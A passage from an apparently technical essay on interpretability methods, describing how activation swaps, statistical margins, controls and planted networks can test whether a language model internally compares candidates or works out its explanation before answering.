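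Three swaps on the worked item would separate these possibilities. In the second and third, the swapped value comes from a donor prompt where it was the highest:

| Swap | If the model compares values | If the swap carries a "winner" mark | If the model uses a lookup or has already settled on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from 5 to 9 | C | C | B |
| C from 5 to 7 | B | C | B |
| B from 8 to 4 | C | B | B |

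An edit that merely promotes the letter C would produce C in both of the first two rows. Only a comparison would produce the full pattern of C, B, C.

A settled answer may come from a search that ended in an earlier layer, so the researcher should repeat the swaps at every layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a model answering a multiple-choice question by first forming a pointer to the correct option's position and then using it to find the letter. If the model searches, value swaps should work in early layers and stop working around the layer where pointer swaps start working.

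### How many items?

If a swap changes the answer in a proportion $p$ of $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 items and a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If two conditions each use a separate set of 200 items, the margin for the difference between them is about 10 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many items. Using the same items in both conditions usually reduces the margin for the difference, because one condition can't get harder items than the other.

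The swaps should be chosen so that the predicted answer stays the same in about half of them. Otherwise, a method that only disrupts the model's first choice could score well. A random edit of the same size, like the steering baseline that Cox and colleagues used, would show how often disruption alone changes the answer.

### Why a successful swap can mislead

Distributed alignment search trains the mapping that decides what to swap, so a successful swap may reflect what the mapping learned rather than how the network computes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained such mappings on language models with random weights, which cannot do any task, and swaps through these mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention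 accuracy on a task about who receives an object in a sentence.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an older problem in philosophy. Some definitions of computation are so loose that almost any system counts as performing any computation. Philosophers had assumed that causal requirements would prevent this, but the proof shows that these requirements do not if the mapping is unrestricted.

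The proof guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For the digit task, they should restrict the mapping to a rotation and a few coordinates, and test it on new lists and new combinations of values. Repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights would show how much the mapping can achieve by itself.

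Even these restrictions may not be enough, because *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear mappings can also create false positives. In one case, the paper's swaps made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a model preferred a singular or a plural verb, though English has no such rule. The mapping had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

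Their other example is harder to spot, because a researcher might expect to find the false mechanism. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so one carries the 1 to get 91. They used the mapping to switch this carry off in Llama 3.1 8B, which should make the model answer 81, and such swaps were highly effective. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it apparently did not need those dimensions to add.

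In the digit task, a false mapping of this kind could join a direction that tracks C's value to one that promotes the letter C. It might even pass the tests with 7 and 9, if only the stronger push is enough to overcome the model's preference for B. Three further checks would help:

- **Change the rival.** If B's value is 8, C should start to win between 7 and 9. If B's value is 6, C should start to win between 5 and 7.
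- **Reverse the question.** A mapping trained on "Which is largest?" should also work for "Which is smallest?" Lowering C from 5 to 2 should then make C the answer, whereas the false mapping would push the model away from C.
- **Remove the value.** Deleting the coordinates that hold the values should make the model much less accurate, unless it has another way to find the answer.

A swap can also work because it changes something related to the value. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. When two metric lengths were close, two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in a small Qwen3 model's preferences. The true difference, which the model would use if it converted both lengths to the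 same unit and compared them, explained only 2%.

The researchers then trained swaps for several rival sets of variables. Swaps of the converted lengths did better than chance, but swaps of the differences in number and unit did better still at every layer they reported. A better-than-chance score was therefore not enough to show which variables best described the model's method. A model could likewise compare hotels by weighing the difference in room price against the difference in taxi fare, without computing a total. A study of hidden search should test rival variables like these under the same conditions.

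### Unnatural activations

An edit can put a network into a state that no real prompt would produce, and its response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that are normally inactive. In a small artificial circuit, adding the average difference between two classes flipped a decision by activating a unit that stayed off for every natural input.

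One safeguard is to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the edited activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. The distance counts a shift as large if natural activations rarely vary in that direction. The library flags distances above 2 by default. But typical distances grow with the number of dimensions, and in 1,000 dimensions even an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 32. A safer threshold would come from natural activations that the researcher did not use to calculate the mean and covariance.

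In the digit task, the researcher can check more directly by writing a prompt in which C really has the value 9 and comparing its activations with those after the swap. If they differ a lot, a partial remedy proposed by Grant and colleagues is to penalise unnatural activations while training the mapping. In one experiment, a small penalty made the swapped activations more natural without reducing the swaps' accuracy.

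### Why a failed swap can mislead

A model may have more than one route to an answer, so changing one route may have no visible effect. When Sharma and colleagues put the question after a list of items, the model relied on attention heads that pick out items matching the question. Disabling these heads, fewer than 2% of the total, cut accuracy on an item-selection task from 100% to 22.5%. On a counting task, disabling the corresponding heads left accuracy at 89.8%, so the model must have had another way to count. Changing a single head often didn't affect the answer, partly because other heads counteracted the change.

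A swap made too late can also miss a real comparison. Suppose the model records at B whether B is the largest so far, as Qwen seems to do with plain numbers. Changing A's value after that would have no effect, even though the model had already used it. Before concluding that a model does not compare values, a researcher should try swaps starting from the first layer where the value is readable, and swaps at several layers and positions together.

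Positive controls show whether the protocol can detect a search at all. A researcher can build a network that is known to search, run the protocol on it, and see whether the swaps give the expected results. Several tools could help:

- *Tracr* (2023) converts human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer.
- *InterpBench* (2024) provides more than 80 small trained transformers with known internal circuits.
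- Interchange intervention training, which *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes, trains a network so that swaps have the effects a chosen algorithm requires.

The comparison could be compact. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) proves that one attention head and a linear classifier can find the smallest or largest number in a list. If there are $M$ possible numbers, the head needs vectors with $8 \ln M$ entries, rounded up, which is 19 for the ten digits. A planted search could look up the value of each pair in a few earlier layers, then use a head like this to choose the highest.

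The researcher should also build a network that uses a shortcut, such as choosing the pair whose index points to the largest digit in its own list. The value swaps should work in the searching network and fail in this one. If they fail in both, a negative result for a real language model would be only weak evidence against hidden search. Success with planted networks would be encouraging but not conclusive, since their circuits are probably much tidier than those of a model trained on ordinary text.

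### Candidates that the prompt does not list

So far, the prompt has supplied all the candidates. In a harder test, the researcher would ask the model which Baltic state has the shortest name. The model has to come up with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, find their lengths (7, 6 and 9 letters) and choose Latvia. Models read tokens rather than letters, so the researcher should first check that the model can give the length of each name when asked directly.

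These candidates have no positions of their own in the prompt, so the researcher would have to look for them in the last few tokens before the answer, or in filler tokens added to give the model more room. The researcher would need to find all three names and their lengths there, and show that the lengths affect the choice. Changing the model's internal value for Estonia's length from 7 to 5 should make Estonia the answer, while changing it to 8 should leave the answer at Latvia.

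The researcher could also suppress the winning candidate and see which one replaces it. If the question asks for the shortest name, suppressing Latvia should produce Estonia. If it asks for the name whose second letter comes earliest in the alphabet, the answer is again Latvia, but suppressing it should produce Lithuania, because "i" comes before "s". A model with a fixed second choice would give the same replacement both times.

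This test alone would not show that the model had compared all three names before the edit, because later layers might evaluate the other two for the first time once Latvia is removed. It would be stronger evidence to find that the model represents the lengths of the names "Estonia" and "Lithuania" in the unedited run, and that changing those representations affects the answer.

### Changing a reason before the answer

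A similar swap can test for a precomputed explanation. The researcher asks the model to give its letter and then state the value of each pair, but changes B's internal value from 8 to 4 before the model answers. This change is more useful than raising C to 9 because 4 appears nowhere in the worked item, while C's list already contains a 9 that the model could cite by mistake.

| Answer | Value stated for B | Most likely interpretation |
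|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | The answer and the explanation both use the changed value |
| C | 8 | The answer uses the changed value, but the model works out the explanation again from the prompt |
| B | 4 | The explanation uses the changed value, but the answer does not |
| B | 8 | Neither uses the changed value, or the swap failed |

The first result would be the best evidence that the model worked out its explanation before answering, because the same internal reason would have shaped both its choice and its explanation. In the second result, the model would choose C but state values that make B the best option.

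The edit should affect only the prompt positions, where the model stores B's value before it answers, so that the edit cannot put the 4 directly into the explanation. To test the effect of the answer alone, the researcher can also write "C" as the model's answer in separate runs without the swap and let the model continue. The model might then invent values that justify C. If it often gave B's value as 4 in these runs, the first result would be much weaker evidence.

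The hotel example allows a test that changes the reason but not the answer. A donor prompt could price hotel B at £40 for the room and £60 for the taxi, instead of £95 and £5, which keeps the total at £100. Swapping in these two prices leaves B the cheapest hotel overall, but gives it the cheapest room and the most expensive taxi. A model with a precomputed explanation should still choose B, but give the cheap room as its reason instead of the cheap taxi. If it still mentions the £5 taxi, it probably took that reason from the prompt after choosing.
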